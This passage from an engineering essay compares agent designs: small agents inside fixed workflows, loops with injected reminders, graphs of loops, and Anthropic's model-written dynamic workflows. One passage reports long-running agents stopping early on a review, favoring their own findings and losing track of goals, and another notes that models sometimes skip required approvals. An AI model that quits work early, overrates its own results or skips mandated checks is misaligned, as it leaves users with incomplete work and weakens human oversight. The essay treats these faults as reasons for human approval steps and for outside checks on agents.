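Developers outside the big vendors had reached a similar design earlier. *12 Factor Agents* (Dex, 2025) sets out principles for building agents that are good enough for paying customers. Dex Horthy works at HumanLayer, which sells a way for agents to get approval from people. According to AI Engineer, the conference where he presented the principles, they draw on conversations with more than 100 founders and engineers.

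Dex tried most of the frameworks and found that good products sold as agents were mostly ordinary software, with model calls at a few points where they helped. Most builders gave up on the plain loop when they saw that anything past 10 to 20 turns became "a big mess that the LLM can't recover from". The agent got lost in the long history and kept retrying the same broken approach. Dex therefore recommends small agents of 3 to 10 steps, perhaps 20 at most, inside a larger program that is mainly fixed.

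HumanLayer's own deployment bot works like this:

1. A person approves a code change. Fixed code installs it on a test system and runs the tests.
2. Fixed code starts a small agent and tells it to deploy the change to the live system.
3. The agent proposes deploying the frontend, the part users see. The program pauses and asks a person.
4. The person refuses and asks, in plain English, for the backend to go first.
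5. The agent proposes the backend, then the frontend, and the person approves each one.
6. Fixed code runs the tests again on the live system. If they fail, it can hand over to another agent that undoes the change.

The model interprets the comment in step 4 and revises the plan, which is useful if the right order varies between releases. If the backend should always go first, two lines of code would have enforced that order, and the person wouldn't have had to refuse the plan.

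The pause in step 3 comes after the model chooses a tool and before the program runs it. If a framework can't save its state at that point, the team may have to keep the agent away from anything risky or let it act unchecked. Dex says builders should want the ability to interrupt an agent there more than any other framework feature, and prefers that teams write the loop themselves so they can add it.

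Dex wants developers to own their prompts, context and control flow, which usually means dropping the library. But Dex also wants code to determine most of the sequence of steps. *12 Factor Agents* therefore opposes handing most of that sequence to the model, a change that people conflate with dropping the library.

The limit of 10 to 20 turns was out of date within months for at least some work, since Manus's agents ran for much longer. The approvals don't depend on that limit, because a company may want a person to be responsible for changes to its live system however many steps the model can manage.

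### Ronacher keeps the loop and adds to it

Armin Ronacher, an open-source developer, agrees that the plain loop is not enough but doesn't go back to a workflow. His *Agent Design Is Still Hard* (2025) describes an agent that works mostly by writing and running code and reports to its user by email.

His team had used Vercel's library to connect to different models but ran its own loop, a choice he wouldn't make again. Models differ in how they handle caching and in the tools their providers run for them, and the library's common format didn't cover these differences. For instance, Anthropic's web search tool regularly corrupted the message history when he used it through the library.

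Most of the additions put information into the loop at the right moment. After a tool call, the program can remind the model of its goal, suggest how to fix a failed call, or warn it that something has changed in the background. If the agent resumes after a failure and is working from broken data, the program adds a message suggesting that it go back a few steps. Work that will probably take several attempts goes to a sub-agent, which returns the result and a short note on what failed, so the errors don't fill the main history.

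Ronacher's agent had a problem with email much like Vivint's. It is meant to write to the user by calling an output tool, but sometimes it finishes without doing so. If the tool hasn't run, Ronacher's program adds a message encouraging the model to use it. This leaves the wording and timing to the model but, unlike a fixed trigger for sending surveys, doesn't guarantee that the email goes out.

Ronacher found testing the hardest problem, and fixed workflows are easier to test. A team can save the input to the third node of a graph, write down the expected output, and rerun that test after every change. In a loop, the input to the twelfth model call depends on what the model did in the first eleven. Ronacher concluded that he would have to test with recordings of real runs or by instrumenting the whole agent, and none of the products he tried satisfied him.

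### Graphs that connect loops

Explicit graphs became popular again in July 2026, after Peter Steinberger, who created the agent OpenClaw and then joined OpenAI, jokingly asked on X whether people were still talking about loops or had shifted to graphs. Shukla (2026), in *How to Implement Graph Engineering*, says the post had 2.6 million views by the end of the day and was making fun of how fast the field renames things. According to i-SCOOP's *What is graph engineering*, the term "graph engineering" had three competing definitions and one fabricated study behind it within 48 hours. WiLine's *'Loop Engineering Is Dead'* quotes Harrison Chase's reaction, "it's basically just langgraph?"

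The idea is old, as The AI Corner's *One Sensor Is Not a System* points out. David Harel formalized diagrams of this kind in 1987, and companies have long used tools such as Airflow to run jobs in a set order. What's different is the content of the nodes. *Loop and Graph Engineering* defines a graph as G = (V, E), where each node in V may be a complete model loop, a script or a human approval, and each edge in E passes a result in an agreed format from one node to another. The graph can finish no faster than its slowest path:

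*L*(graph) ≥ max over paths *p* of the sum of *L*(*v*) for every node *v* in *p*

Suppose the refund shop uses four loops to investigate a lost parcel. Three search the courier's records (4 minutes), the warehouse log (6 minutes) and the payments (5 minutes), and the fourth combines their findings (2 minutes). Run one after another, they take 17 minutes. If the three searches run in parallel, the job takes at least 8 minutes, 6 for the slowest search and 2 to combine the findings. The shop still pays for all four loops, and it can't run the courier and warehouse searches in parallel if the second needs the first one's answer.

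LangChain, which makes LangGraph, is an obvious advocate of graphs. *3 Years of Graph Engineering with LangGraph* (Runkle and Chase, 2026) treats loops and graphs as implementation details and calls loops simple graphs. That is true but doesn't help anyone decide who should control the sequence of steps. i-SCOOP cites research by Google DeepMind and MIT in which using teams of agents improved results on work that splits into parallel parts and worsened them on sequential work. This is the most relevant evidence in the debate, and it supports graphs only for some jobs. i-SCOOP also notes that the research agent GPT Researcher moved in the opposite direction, replacing its graph-shaped pipeline with a harness in which the agent plans as it goes. Shukla, whose company sells software testing, thinks most tasks need just one loop, an outside check and a hard stop.

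Anthropic's case is more surprising, because Claude Code is the standard example of a simple loop. In late May 2026, Anthropic added "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that starts and coordinates tens to hundreds of subagents. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) lists three faults that get worse the longer one agent works in a single context window. The agent stops early, for example after 35 of the 50 items in a security review, it favors its own results, and it gradually loses track of the goal, especially after compaction drops a detail. The first two faults also appeared in Anthropic's long-running harness.

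A script prevents early stopping by keeping the list in code. In simplified form:

```
findings = for each item in items:  agent("review " + item)
checked  = for each f in findings:  agent("try to disprove " + f)
return agent("write a summary of " + checked)
```

The program starts an agent for every item, so no agent can decide that 35 are enough. A separate agent checks each finding, as Rajasekaran's evaluator did. Anthropic's documentation says that such a workflow "moves the plan into code". The user can read the script before it runs and save it as a command to use again. The program stops the script from using random numbers or the current time, so that an interrupted run can repeat the same calls when it restarts.

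| Design | Who sets the order | What happens inside a step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflow of 2023 and 2024 | The developer | Usually one model call or ordinary code |
| Graph of loops | The developer | A model loop, a script or an approval |
| Dynamic workflow | The model, before the run | A model loop |
| Saved dynamic workflow | The model once, then nobody | A model loop |

These graphs restore part of the old design, in which code decides which stage comes next and what passes between stages. But an agent inside a stage can search, try things and recover from errors, which a single model call in a 2023 chain couldn't do. A model writes the code for a saved dynamic workflow, but the steps between stages are as fixed as in any workflow Octomind might have written.

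Anthropic publishes no measurements of dynamic workflows in the article, but says that they often use more tokens and that most ordinary coding tasks don't need a panel of five reviewers.

### What better models would change

People who favor loops reply that this structure compensates for the weaknesses of models that have since been surpassed. Anthropic makes a milder version of this argument when it compares static workflows, which developers write in advance, with dynamic ones. It says static workflows tend to be generic because they have to handle every case, while Opus 4.8 is capable enough to write a workflow for the task at hand. This approach keeps the structure but has the model write it instead of developers.

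The reply is strongest against Dex's main complaint. Agents now run for far more than 20 turns, and a team that split its agent into small pieces in 2025 because long runs failed should try joining some of them. The reply is also fairly strong on forgotten instructions, because newer models should forget them less often. How much less often needs testing, since in June 2026 Anthropic was still describing early stopping and lost goals.

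Required approvals and identity checks are still a reason to keep a fixed workflow. A company or regulator requires these steps, and a model that complies 99.9% of the time still skips them for one customer in a thousand.

A better model gets more answers right, but it may still reach them by a different route each time. This makes tests hard to repeat, so the team has to judge whole runs. Cost and delay fall as models get cheaper and faster, but they remain hard to predict because the number of calls in a loop still varies. This matters to a company that has to quote a price or answer a phone. A team that chooses a small, cheap model doesn't benefit from what the best one can do. It also can't assume that a fixed plan will help, because Haiku did badly in Starace's study when it had to plan first.

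Only 39% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey had been compared with an alternative that wasn't an agent. Microsoft suggested in 2024 that teams build a simple fixed path first and use it as the baseline for anything more complex. Teams could use the same baseline to tell when a newer model in a loop has overtaken the fixed path. Dex expects agents to take over the surrounding graph piece by piece as models improve, and recommends extending them only as far as quality holds up.
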